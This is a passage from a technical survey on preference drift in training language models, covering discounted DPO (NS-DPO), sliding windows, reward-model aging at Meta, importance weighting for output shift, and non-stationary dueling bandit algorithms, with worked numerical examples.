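A vote from $k$ periods before the latest has weight $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma=0.95$, a vote loses half its weight in about 14 periods. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weighted loss becomes the standard loss. NS-DPO replaces the reward $r$ with DPO's implied reward and needs no more computing power than DPO.

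The model has a single reward function, meant to describe the present, and no parameter for the past. An old vote therefore shifts the model's rewards in the same direction as an identical new vote, but by less.

A sliding window gives full weight to every vote from the last $w$ periods and none to older votes. It differs most from exponential decay on subjects that raters judged only long ago. Suppose the raters in the running example had judged medical answers only in the first batch. A window covering the last two batches would drop those votes. Exponential decay with $\gamma=0.5$ would keep them at an eighth of their original weight, and with no newer votes on medical answers to outweigh them, they could still determine which medical answers score higher.

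### The running example with a discount factor of 0.5

The weights of the four batches, from oldest to newest, are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.875. The fitted win share is the weighted average of the four shares:

$$\frac{0.125(0.500)+0.25(0.599)+0.5(0.690)+1(0.769)}{1.875} = 0.707.$$

Discounting older comparisons raises the estimated gap from 0.57 to 0.88 logits. This cuts the error from 0.63 to 0.32 under reading B, where the right gap is 1.2, but raises it from 0.57 to 0.88 under reading A, where the right gap is 0.

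Discounting also makes the estimate noisier, because it uses less of the data. The effective sample size measures how much is left. It is the number of equally weighted votes that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In this example it is $1.875^2/1.328$, or about 2.6 batches out of 4. With 1,000 votes per batch, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.96, which excludes both 0 and 1.2.

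The next table repeats the calculation for other discount factors. Its last two columns give the approximate typical error under reading B, from outdated votes and chance combined.

| Discount factor | Fitted gap | Effective batches | Error, 20 votes per batch | Error, 1,000 votes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.57 | 4.0 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 3.8 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
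| 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.6 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.09 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Latest batch only | 1.20 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

With 20 votes per batch, the best discount factor is about 0.35, which gives an error of 0.40. With 1,000 votes, as with the kernel, it is hard to do better than using only the latest batch. A sliding window over the last two batches would give a gap of 0.99, and one over the last three would give 0.78. Under reading A, the error is the fitted gap, so it increases with each row down the table.

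In a long record, the effective sample size approaches $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ periods, and the weighted average age of the votes approaches $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ periods. For a discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$, these limits are 39 and 19 periods, however many years of votes the company has. If preferences drift at a steady rate, the fitted model therefore reflects roughly what people wanted 19 periods ago.

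### Learning error and tracking error

Son and colleagues split the error of the method into two parts. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the longer response won comparison $i$ and 0 if it lost, let $g_{t_i}$ be the true gap when the vote was cast, and let $g_T$ be the true gap now. The difference between the vote and today's win probability is

$$v_i-\sigma(g_T) = \underbrace{v_i-\sigma(g_{t_i})}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\sigma(g_{t_i})-\sigma(g_T)}_{\text{tracking}}.$$

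The learning part is random error that averages zero and cancels out as votes accumulate. The tracking part is the change in people's preferences since the vote, and more votes from the same period do not reduce it. In the running example, it is −0.27 for the first batch, −0.17 for the second and −0.08 for the third. After weighting with $\gamma=0.5$, these differences lower the fitted win share from 76.9% to 70.7%.

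The theory covers a simplified language model, whose chance of writing a response depends on a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features, as if training changed only the last layer. It limits the total change in the $d$ weights to a variation budget $B$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\rVert \le B.$$

Here $\theta^*_t$ is the list of weights that best fit the preferences of period $t$. The whole budget may go into one sudden change or into many small ones. The proof also assumes that the number of votes in each period lies between a fixed positive minimum and a fixed maximum, and that the reference model's responses vary in every feature. A company that stops collecting votes for several weeks does not meet the first condition.

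Leaving out constants, the error in the estimated weights is at most

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\frac{B}{T(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}}_{\text{tracking}}$$

for $n$ votes. A lower $\gamma$ shrinks the tracking term. It also has a cost, which enters when Son and colleagues convert this error into regret, the expected reward under current preferences that the trained model misses compared with the best possible one. The conversion multiplies both terms by a factor of about $\sqrt{T(1-\gamma)}$, which grows as $\gamma$ falls because less of the data counts.

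To balance the two effects, they recommend

$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ should be lower when there is more drift and higher when there are more features or a longer record. If nothing changes, $B$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 1, which gives ordinary DPO. In the running example, there is one parameter, the total change is 1.2, and the present is the fifth period, so $\gamma$ is $1-\sqrt{1.2/5}$, or 0.51. This is only a rough guide because the theory leaves out constants.

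With this choice, regret is of order $d\,B^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for standard methods when preferences do not change. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many votes under drift, rather than 4 times as many. Much of the difference arises because discounting makes less use of older votes. The factor $\sqrt{T(1-\gamma)}$ grows like $T^{1/4}$, and since votes arrive at a limited rate per period, this changes the learning term from order $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-1/4}$.

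The guarantee depends on drift tapering off. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound stops shrinking as data arrives. The developer must also know $B$ beforehand. Son and colleagues treat it as a known constant in the theory, but estimating it would require tracking the preferences, which the method was meant to avoid.

### Tests on simulated drift

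The experiment closest to the theory uses eight weights and 16 possible responses to each prompt. The true weights stay fixed for 33 periods, rotate 90 degrees over the next 33, and stay fixed for the last 34. Each period supplies 20 comparisons. The trained model is then tested on how often it picks the winner in 100 new comparisons from period 101.

Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO and sliding windows of 33 and 50 periods did much better, and NS-DPO reached its final accuracy in fewer training steps. Its accuracy stayed above 80% for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.97, and above 0.97 it began to behave like DPO. Sliding windows were more sensitive to their length. The best length was 33 periods, which covers only votes cast after the change was over. Longer windows included conflicting votes and lost accuracy, while a window of 10 reached similar final accuracy but trained more slowly.

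The total change in this simulation is about 3.1, so the recommended formula gives a discount factor of 0.94. That is within the range that worked, and it gives an effective sample size of about 31 periods, close to the best window. The formula is less useful for language models, which have thousands of features. With 4,000 features and the same total change, it would give 0.997, and the oldest of the 100 periods would keep about three quarters of its weight. Son and colleagues set the discount factor in other ways in their language-model tests.

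All of those tests used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, and fine-tuned it. One test drew on GlobalOpinionQA, which records the share of people in each country who chose each answer to survey questions about world affairs, and converted those shares into votes between pairs of answers. The votes reflected opinion in the United States for the first 33 periods, then moved gradually toward opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil and stayed there for the last 33. The data included only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. On new questions, NS-DPO with a discount factor of 0.95 predicted the later country's preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for DPO.

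This experiment also tested a simpler remedy, writing the date into each prompt and training with ordinary DPO. The model could then learn how preferences depend on the date while retaining the old ones. Adding dates performed about as well as DPO without them. One possible reason is that the test date never occurs in training, so the model has to infer from a number that period 101 resembles period 100 more than period 1.

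Two further experiments used automatic labels. In the first, Son and colleagues gave each of 10,000 UltraFeedback comparisons a random date from 1 to 100 and let one reward model, PairRM, choose the winners up to a switching date. From then on, another reward model, ArmoRM, chose them. They varied both the date and the share of comparisons on which the two disagreed, from 50% to 100%. The advantage of NS-DPO grew with the disagreement and with a later switch, reaching about 20 percentage points. Some arithmetic explains the effect of the date:

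| New labels begin in period | Share of votes with new labels | Share of total weight at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

When the switch comes in period 81 and the two reward models always disagree, four fifths of the votes contradict the preferences used in the test. Ordinary DPO learns the majority preference, whereas discounting gives most of the weight to the newer votes, even though they are the minority. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, the two methods performed about equally.

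In the other experiment, the labels for 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset switched from following a reward for helpfulness to following one for safety. The two rewards can conflict, for instance when someone asks how to rob a store. NS-DPO again did better than DPO, and its lead was larger when the switch was more recent. With a gradual change between periods 33 and 66, it led by more than 10 percentage points. The printed formula for this gradual change jumps to the new reward at period 33 and then moves back toward the old one, which looks like a misprint that reverses the intended change.

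### Limits of the evidence

Son and colleagues simulated the drift in every experiment. The survey answers came from real people in two countries, but no test used votes cast by the same population at different dates. In each gradual schedule, the simulated preferences also stopped changing well before the end, so the newest third of the data matched the test. The running example is harder because the liking for length is still rising in the last batch. If it rises again, to 1.6 in a fifth batch, the discounted estimate of 0.88 will be just over half the preference in that batch.

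For the switch from helpfulness to safety, they calculated the discount factor from the date of the switch, $t_{\text{cp}}$:

$$\gamma = 1-\frac{\ln 100}{100-t_{\text{cp}}}.$$

For a switch in period 66, the formula gives a discount factor of 0.86. A vote from around the switch then has less than 1% of the weight of the newest vote, so the formula in effect uses the switch date to exclude earlier votes. A developer who knew the date could drop those votes directly. The other two language-model experiments used a fixed factor of 0.95, and their results are better evidence for a company that does not know when preferences changed. Such a company could choose the factor the way a kernel's bandwidth is chosen, by testing how well earlier votes predict later ones. But in the running example, that test would favor heavy discounting under either reading.

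Son and colleagues also report that NS-DPO matched DPO on data without drift, and conclude that using it does no harm when drift is too small to matter. That is plausible with 10,000 labels from a single reward model. But over 100 periods, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the effective sample to about 39% of the data, which might noticeably lower accuracy for a small company with noisy human votes. A test with 500 comparisons would not detect a small loss in accuracy, because its standard error is about 2 percentage points.

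Measuring success by accuracy also hides some differences, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of a gap. In the running example, gaps of 0.57, 0.88 and 1.2 would all score the same on fourth-batch votes. They would produce different chatbots, though, because at a penalty strength of 0.5 they multiply the odds of writing the longer response by 3.1, 5.8 and 11.

The most important limitation is that every test treats the final period's labels as correct. If PairRM's labels were correct and ArmoRM's were an error introduced at period 81, the same experiment would favor DPO. The two sets of labels disagree completely, so any model that agrees with the new labels 60% of the time agrees with the old ones 40% of the time. The experiments show that NS-DPO recovers the latest preference better than DPO does, but they don't test whether the latest preference is the right one to learn.

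### Changes in real votes

Both kinds of change seem to occur in the same dataset of real votes. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They ran five sessions of 60 comparisons each over up to two weeks and analyzed the 404 people who completed at least three. On repeated comparisons, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

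Keswani and colleagues trained a neural Bradley-Terry model on one session of a person's answers and tested it on later sessions. For the 153 least consistent people, error rose with the number of comparisons since training in three of four cases, which seems to be a reason to discount their older answers. However, these people kept changing how much each feature of a patient mattered to them, and the researchers suggest that some of this change may be random. If so, their latest answers are no more reliable than their earlier ones.

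Another 196 people, nearly half the sample, came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, in which case a model should learn from their early answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the late answers better. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone which explanation was right. The two explanations match readings A and B of the running example, but here the data come from actual people.

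For the remaining 55, answers to repeated comparisons varied but the underlying pattern of choices stayed about the same, so discounting older votes would only throw away useful data. Keswani and colleagues, who cite NS-DPO, suggest reweighting for legitimate changes of preference and noise-robust methods for random instability. A single discount factor cannot do both for a mixed group of raters. The study covers laypeople's moral choices over days, so its findings may not apply well to paid raters who compare chatbot responses for months.

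### Other uses of recency

*PEARL* (2026) addresses the case where only some users' preferences may have changed. It aims to discard what a system learned about those users while keeping what it knows about the rest. In one of its simulations, 75% of users moved toward the opposite of their original preferences over three rounds of training and then stopped. Every method lost reward during the change. Afterwards, *PEARL* recovered from 0.589 to 0.641 and finished 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method, which always chooses what currently looks best.

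Recency can also enter the loss as a margin, the lead that the model must give the preferred item. *What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* (2025) uses this approach for language models that recommend products. It divides the strength of each past preference by the square root of its age, then makes the margin proportional to the ratio of the preferred item's result to the other's. If a person liked both items equally, but the preferred one yesterday and the other four days ago, the margin is twice what it would be for equal ages. Square-root decay is slow, leaving a preference with a tenth of its strength after 100 days, while a daily discount factor of 0.95 would leave 0.6%.

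*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies decay within a conversation, where what the user wants may change. The paper claims to present the first framework to build temporal decay into preference optimization, although NS-DPO had already discounted comparisons by age. Neither this method nor the margin for recommendations determines how much an old batch of raters' votes should count, because both concern the user's own history.

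### The case for aiming at the present

Son and colleagues defend their target with two of the eight definitions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compared. Privileged Reward evaluates everything by a single set of preferences that the designer considers correct, which in NS-DPO are present preferences. Initial Reward evaluates everything by a person's preferences at the start, and it applies because a model trained only once keeps serving the same preferences as they slowly become outdated.

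The argument for discounting older comparisons is strongest when new information has made them wrong. If a medicine is withdrawn in week four, votes cast in week one for answers that recommended it should lose their influence. The argument is weaker in an example from Carroll and colleagues. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then asks it to order fast food. Discounting would favor the later request. Whether that respects her or lets her down depends on facts about Alice that are not in her two requests.

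Carroll and colleagues list weaknesses of both definitions. Privileged Reward requires someone to decide which preferences are correct, and preferences are not correct just because they are the most recent. Initial Reward can lock people into the preferences they started with. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns a man's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then encourages those patterns even if he would have come to question them. Retraining on newer preferences may not help, because by then the chatbot's influence may have led him to endorse the same patterns again.

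A similar loop can arise when raters come to prefer long answers because they keep reading long answers from the chatbot their votes train. If a company discounted old votes and retrained every month, the chatbot's answers would get longer, and the next votes would reflect even more exposure to long answers. The main evidence against this habit is the votes cast before it began, and with a monthly discount factor of 0.5, those votes keep less than 2% of their weight after six months.

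## Training only on recent batches

A developer can also drop old comparisons instead of discounting them. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have explained how they treat old comparisons. Their reasons mostly concern output shift (the change in a model's responses during training) rather than the raters. Remedies for output shift do not work for rater drift or preference change.

### Buffers and weekly batches

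In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano et al. (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. While an agent was still learning, contractors compared one- to two-second clips of its behavior, and a neural network learned a reward from their choices. For the Atari games, the network trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, a window set by number of labels rather than by time. The researchers wanted new labels to keep enough weight as the total grew, because the agent's behavior in the clips could have changed. A run with human feedback used 5,500 labels, so by the end the buffer had dropped about 2,500 of them.

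Christiano and colleagues tested training without new labels, but not training without the buffer. When they collected all the labels at the start, the network learned only part of the true reward. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys. The labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. This simulated rater never changed, so output shift alone made the early labels inadequate.

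Meta trained the helpfulness reward model for the chat version of Llama 2 on every batch of helpfulness comparisons it had collected, including the old ones. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 weekly batches with 1,418,091 comparisons in total. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and marked how strong their preference was. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy on a newer model's responses, so Meta collected new comparisons on the latest versions before each round of tuning. It also added public datasets of other models' responses, because these did no visible harm and might help the reward model generalize.

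Later batches nevertheless had more influence because they were larger. The first had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. The first seven weeks supplied 20% of the votes, and the last four supplied 55%. If the batches in the running example had sizes in the ratio 1:2:3:4, the pooled gap would rise from 0.57 to 0.77 without any discount factor.

Meta trained the reward model for Llama 3, released in 2024, on all the preference data available in each round, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO so that the pairs would resemble what the current model writes. The split makes sense because a reward model has to score many kinds of response and benefits from variety. DPO directly changes the probabilities of the responses in its training data, which does little good if the current model would almost never write them.

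Meta had already found that training only on recent data can make a model lose some of its skills. When it fine-tuned the third version of Llama 2's chat model only on the best responses from the second version, the result was worse at writing rhyming lines than earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues report that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this, though they give no figures. The data were the model's own responses rather than votes, but a reward model could similarly get worse at judging poems if the latest batch contained few of them.

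### The rise of near-ties in Llama 2

Raters for Llama 2 marked each preferred response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Over the 14 batches, the share of near-ties grew sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the responses improving, because it is hard to choose between two good answers.

That explanation is plausible, but the raters and their task also changed. Meta hired more raters over time, and those who stayed became faster. It also asked for harder prompts and longer conversations. Raters who work faster may read less carefully, which would lower their sharpness and shrink the gaps fitted to the votes. The gaps would also shrink if better models wrote pairs of responses closer in quality. Votes on new pairs alone can't distinguish these two causes.

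Near-ties also lower a reward model's measured accuracy. On held-out helpfulness votes, Llama 2's helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater rated it significantly better, and 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible. If a fifth of the votes moved from the strongest category to the weakest, accuracy would fall by about five percentage points even if the reward model and the raters' standards stayed the same.

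### How reward models age at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures. It describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In static chats, raters read a finished conversation and judged the last responses, and in interactive chats, they talked to the character and judged its responses at each turn.

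Meta trained four successive reward models between September and December 2024, each on all the votes up to its date. The table shows how often each one predicted the rater's choice in each batch, with static chats first and interactive chats second. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on votes up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
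| October 18 | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| November 18 | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| December 29 | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

On batches collected after their training data, the reward models were roughly 55% to 62% accurate in static chats and 50% to 55% accurate in interactive ones. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 percentage points. Accuracy on earlier batches changed little, never falling by more than two points from one version to the next.

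Near-ties can't explain the poor results on new batches. After training on the December batch, a reward model predicted 74.2% of the static votes, so those votes contained a pattern it had not learned from the earlier ones. Nie and colleagues suggest that the interactive chats involve a larger shift in the data or a harder task. They attribute the good fit across batches to rating guidelines that barely changed.

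The low accuracy on new batches could have causes other than rater drift. During the project, Meta replaced the chat model repeatedly, added image generation, and changed the questions it asked raters as new failures appeared. Any of these changes could make old votes poor predictors of new ones, even if every rater would still judge an old pair the same way.

Stable accuracy on old batches also does not show that the raters' preferences stayed the same. If raters had reversed their preferences, a single reward model would have to compromise between old and new votes, and its accuracy on the old ones would fall. A smaller change may not have this effect. In the running example, the raters' preference for length grows by 1.2 logits between the first batch and the fourth. A reward model trained only on the first batch learns no preference for either response, so it is right 50% of the time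 on every batch. A model trained on all four batches favors the longer response, and it is right 76.9% of the time on the fourth batch and still 50% on the first. A large network might also keep its accuracy on old batches by recognizing the style of each chat model and in effect learning a separate standard for each batch.

Meta deliberately changed its standard for emojis. Emoji use spiked in the eleventh and twelfth versions of the chat model, and the twelfth also did badly with users. Meta then adjusted the rating guidelines and the training data for the next three versions. Older votes for responses full of emojis conflict with the new guidelines, which is a good reason to drop them. Meta chose this change and knows when it happened, which is rarely true of changes in raters' habits.

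Meta also filters out pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, to stop the reward model from relying on such features. The length filter would remove most of the trend in the running example. That is useful under reading A, but under reading B it would remove the evidence that people have come to want longer responses.

Although Meta kept old votes, it preferred recent prompts for the reinforcement learning that followed. In a test with real users, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations had 10.6% higher engagement per active user than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. Conversations from the latest version are closer to those the next model will have, so training on their prompts is again a remedy for output shift.

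### Reweighting old votes toward current responses

Output shift can also happen within a single training run. During training, the twelfth version of Meta's character model moved toward responses that one reward model scored very highly. On users' conversations, that reward model scored the new version's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now tries to keep this win rate below 65%, which limits how far the chat model can move from the responses that raters have judged.

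Another option is to reweight the old votes. If only the responses have changed, an old vote is still a valid judgment of its pair, but the old pairs are no longer representative. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the chance of each answer to a given input stays the same. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each example's loss by how much likelier the example is now than when it was collected. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this to reward models. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote the responses and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the current model, the weight of a comparison is

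$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y^+|x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y^-|x)\,P(y^+ \succ y^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+|x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-|x)\,P(y^+ \succ y^-)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y^+|x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+|x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-|x)}.$$

The probability that the rater prefers $y^+$ is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The developer therefore needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to the old responses, and no new votes.

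Suppose 80% of the old model's long answers are padded and 20% contain worked steps, while the current model's shares are reversed. Raters always pick a padded long answer over a short one 40% of the time and a long answer with worked steps 80% of the time. The long answer therefore wins 48% of the old model's pairs, and a reward model that can measure only length learns to score long answers 0.08 logits below short ones. If short answers are as likely as before, importance weighting multiplies the pairs with worked steps by 4 and those with padding by 0.25. Long answers then win 72% of the weighted votes and score 0.94 logits above short ones, as they would with new votes on the current model's answers. A reward model that could distinguish worked steps from padding would not need the weights, given enough votes.

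Real weights are harder to use. The probability of a whole response is the product of its words' probabilities, so two models can assign it probabilities that differ by enormous factors, and a few pairs would dominate the training. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They train the language model for a while, retrain the reward model on the original votes with new weights, and repeat.

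Ackermann and colleagues tested this with a larger reward model in place of human raters. On a summarization task, the share of summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 62.9% with standard RLHF to 73.6%, averaged over three runs with a small language model. On a chatbot task, the gain was only about three percentage points. Part of the improvement came from another change. Standard RLHF penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point, but they penalized it for moving away from its most recent version. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

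The simulated rater stayed the same throughout, so the experiments tested the method only against output shift. If raters change, the two probabilities in the formula no longer cancel, and each weight must also be multiplied by the probability of the vote now divided by its probability when the rater cast it. In the running example, this factor is 0.769/0.5, or 1.54, for a first-batch vote for the longer response and 0.46 for a vote for the shorter one. Computing these factors requires the current preference, which the developer is trying to estimate. Without them, every weight is 1 because every batch has the same kind of pairs, and the fitted gap stays at 0.57.

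Unlike a cutoff date, importance weighting can give an old vote more weight than a new one if the current model is more likely to write the old pair of responses. But the developer needs to know how likely each response was under the model that wrote it. For Llama 2, each pair came from two versions of the model, so Meta would have to keep every version or record the probabilities when it collected the votes.

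### What discarding costs

If the raters have not drifted, discarding old votes loses information. By the end of training, a buffer of the latest 3,000 out of 5,500 labels gives standard errors about 35% larger than the full set, if all the labels are equally informative. Training only on the last of Llama 2's batches would use 18% of the votes and make standard errors about 2.4 times as large. Touvron and colleagues found that their reward models kept improving as they added data, so discarding the earlier votes would probably have made the models noticeably worse.

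Nie and colleagues trained every reward model in their table on all the votes up to its date, so the table does not show how much old votes helped on the newest batch. A developer could measure this by training one reward model on all the votes and another on the latest batch alone, then testing both on votes from that batch that neither model saw in training. If the first predicts better, the old votes are helping.

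If the second predicts better, the result is harder to interpret because the old votes may concern responses the model no longer writes, the raters may have drifted, or people may want something new. As with the choice of a discount factor, the test cannot show whether the latest votes are the right ones to learn from. To tell a change in the model's responses from a change in the raters, the developer would have to ask raters to judge some of the old pairs again.

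## Dueling bandits with changing preferences

The methods so far start from comparisons that raters have already made. In a dueling bandit, an algorithm also decides what to compare next. In each round it picks two options and learns only which one wins, and it is penalized for picking options worse than the best one. Yue and Joachims introduced the problem in 2009 as a variant of the multi-armed bandit. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, give search engines as an application. An engine can mix two ranked lists of results on one page and count the clicks on each. A chatbot developer could similarly let users vote between two of ten answer styles.

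Because the same options come up repeatedly, votes from different dates are easy to compare. The algorithm can therefore detect a change in preferences and respond while still collecting votes.

### Static and dynamic regret

Let $P_t(a,b)$ be the probability that option $a$ beats option $b$ in round $t$. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, it is the option with the highest score. Some preferences have no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of users rank A > B > C, a third rank B > C > A, and a third rank C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

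If round $t$ has a Condorcet winner $a_t^*$ and the algorithm picks $a_t$ and $b_t$, its regret for the round is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(P_t(a_t^*,a_t)-\tfrac12\big)+\big(P_t(a_t^*,b_t)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

This regret is at most a half, and it is zero only if both picks are as good as the winner. In the fourth batch of the running example, comparing the longer response with the shorter one gives a regret of 0.13. Comparing two longer responses gives zero regret but no information about length, so the algorithm has to accept some regret to learn.

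Static regret compares the algorithm's picks with the single option that would have done best over the whole period. Dynamic regret compares them with the best option at each moment. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, show how much the two can differ. Suppose one of two options always wins in the first half of 100,000 rounds, and the other always wins in the second half. An algorithm that picks the first option every time has a static regret of zero, because always picking the other option would have been no better. Its dynamic regret is 25,000, since each of the last 50,000 rounds adds 0.5.

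If preferences can change without limit, no algorithm can keep dynamic regret low. For example, if a coin toss in each round decided which of two options was certain to win, any choice would have an average regret of 0.25 per round. Every guarantee therefore depends on some measure of how much preferences change.

### Two players with weights

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, run two copies of a learning rule, which they call players. Each player picks one of the two options to compare:

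1. Each player keeps a weight for every option and usually picks an option with probability proportional to its weight. In a small share of rounds it picks at random.
2. The player whose option wins the comparison gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0.
3. Each player raises the weight of its chosen option according to the reward divided by the probability of that choice. A win for an option that it picks 10% of the time counts as 10, which makes up for how rarely it tries that option.
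4. Every option also receives a tiny share of the total weight, so an option that has lost for a long time can recover quickly if preferences change.

Steps 1 to 3 keep static regret to order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ options and $T$ rounds, however preferences change. With the extra weight from step 4, the algorithm can also keep dynamic regret to order $\sqrt{SKT}$ if the rounds divide into $S$ stretches within which preferences stay fixed. Saha and Gupta prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case.

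With ten options, 100,000 rounds and five stretches, $\sqrt{SKT}$ is about 2,200, while the largest possible regret is 50,000. But the full bound also includes a constant and a logarithm, and for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, the logarithm alone multiplies this figure by about 17.5, to roughly 39,000. The bound is more useful for showing how regret grows. Ten times as many rounds with the same number of changes would raise it about 3.2-fold, apart from the logarithm.

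Counting stretches works badly when preferences drift a little in every round, because each round is then a new stretch. For such cases, Saha and Gupta measure the total variation $V$, which adds up the largest change in any win probability from each round to the next. They divide the period into intervals of $\Delta$ rounds and treat preferences as fixed within each one. This gives $T/\Delta$ stretches, so learning costs about $T\sqrt{K/\Delta}$. Ignoring the drift within intervals costs up to about $V\Delta$. The two costs are equal when $\Delta = T^{2/3}K^{1/3}V^{-2/3}$, and the regret is then of order

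$$V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

With $V=1$ in the example, the interval length and the regret are both about 4,600. Choosing the interval length involves the same trade-off as choosing the kernel's bandwidth.

In simulations where win probabilities moved at random, the algorithm had slightly lower dynamic regret over long runs than REX3, an older method that has a guarantee only for static regret. The evidence for a practical advantage is therefore weaker than the theory.

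### Restarting when the best option changes

Saha and Gupta's algorithm reaches $\sqrt{SKT}$ only if $S$ is given in advance, and a developer rarely knows how often users will change their minds. Without $S$, the bound weakens to $S\sqrt{KT}$, or 5,000 in the example. Suk and Agarwal point out that the methods in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) also require the amount of change to be specified beforehand.

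Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm, ANACONDA, does not need this number, and it counts only changes of the Condorcet winner. Suppose one option always beats two others 55% of the time, while the other two take turns beating each other. Preferences change in every round, but the best option stays the same, so these changes shouldn't matter to an algorithm looking for it.

ANACONDA begins with every option on a list of good options and compares random pairs from the list. It drops an option when another has beaten it by a total margin of more than $C\log(T)\,K\sqrt{n}$ over some span of $n$ rounds, where $C$ is a constant. At random times, the algorithm brings back all the options for a limited period, called a replay, in case a dropped option has become the best. If it has dropped every option from the list, it restarts and ignores all earlier votes. With high probability, it restarts only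 if the best option has changed.

Restarting works like a sliding window, except that the votes determine when the window starts. The regret is at most of order $K\sqrt{(S+1)T}\,\log^3 T$, where $S$ is now the number of times the best option changes. For four changes in the example, this is about 7,100 without the logarithms, which is worse than Saha and Gupta's bound of 5,000 for an unknown number of changes. Restarting has the better bound when most changes leave the best option the same. If preferences changed 100 times but the best option changed only four times, the bound for restarting would still be about 7,100, while Saha and Gupta's would be 101,000, which is higher than the largest possible regret.

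The logarithms matter even more here, because $\log^3 T$ is about 1,500 at 100,000 rounds, which puts the full bound far above 50,000. If $C$ were 1, even an option that always lost would stay on the list for about 53,000 rounds. Kleine Buening and Saha do not test the algorithm in the main paper, so it is hard to say how quickly the algorithm would respond in practice.

### Which changes an algorithm can track

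An algorithm doesn't need to track every change in which option is best. If two styles of answer take turns winning 51% of the time, it can stay with either one and accumulate little regret. Suk and Agarwal therefore count only significant shifts. A shift is significant once every option, over some span of $n$ rounds, has accumulated regret of at least $\sqrt{Kn}$, so no option is still safe to keep using.

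They prove that an algorithm cannot always track such shifts, even if every round has a Condorcet winner. In their counterexample, a coin toss in each round chooses between two sets of preferences over three options. Under one set, option 1 always beats option 3, while 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3 by a tiny margin. The other set reverses these results. Option 2 is always almost as good as the best option, so there are no significant shifts. However, every comparison comes out 50–50 on average, so an algorithm cannot learn from the votes which option is safe. Every algorithm has regret of at least $T/8$ on some version of this problem, or 12,500 over 100,000 rounds.

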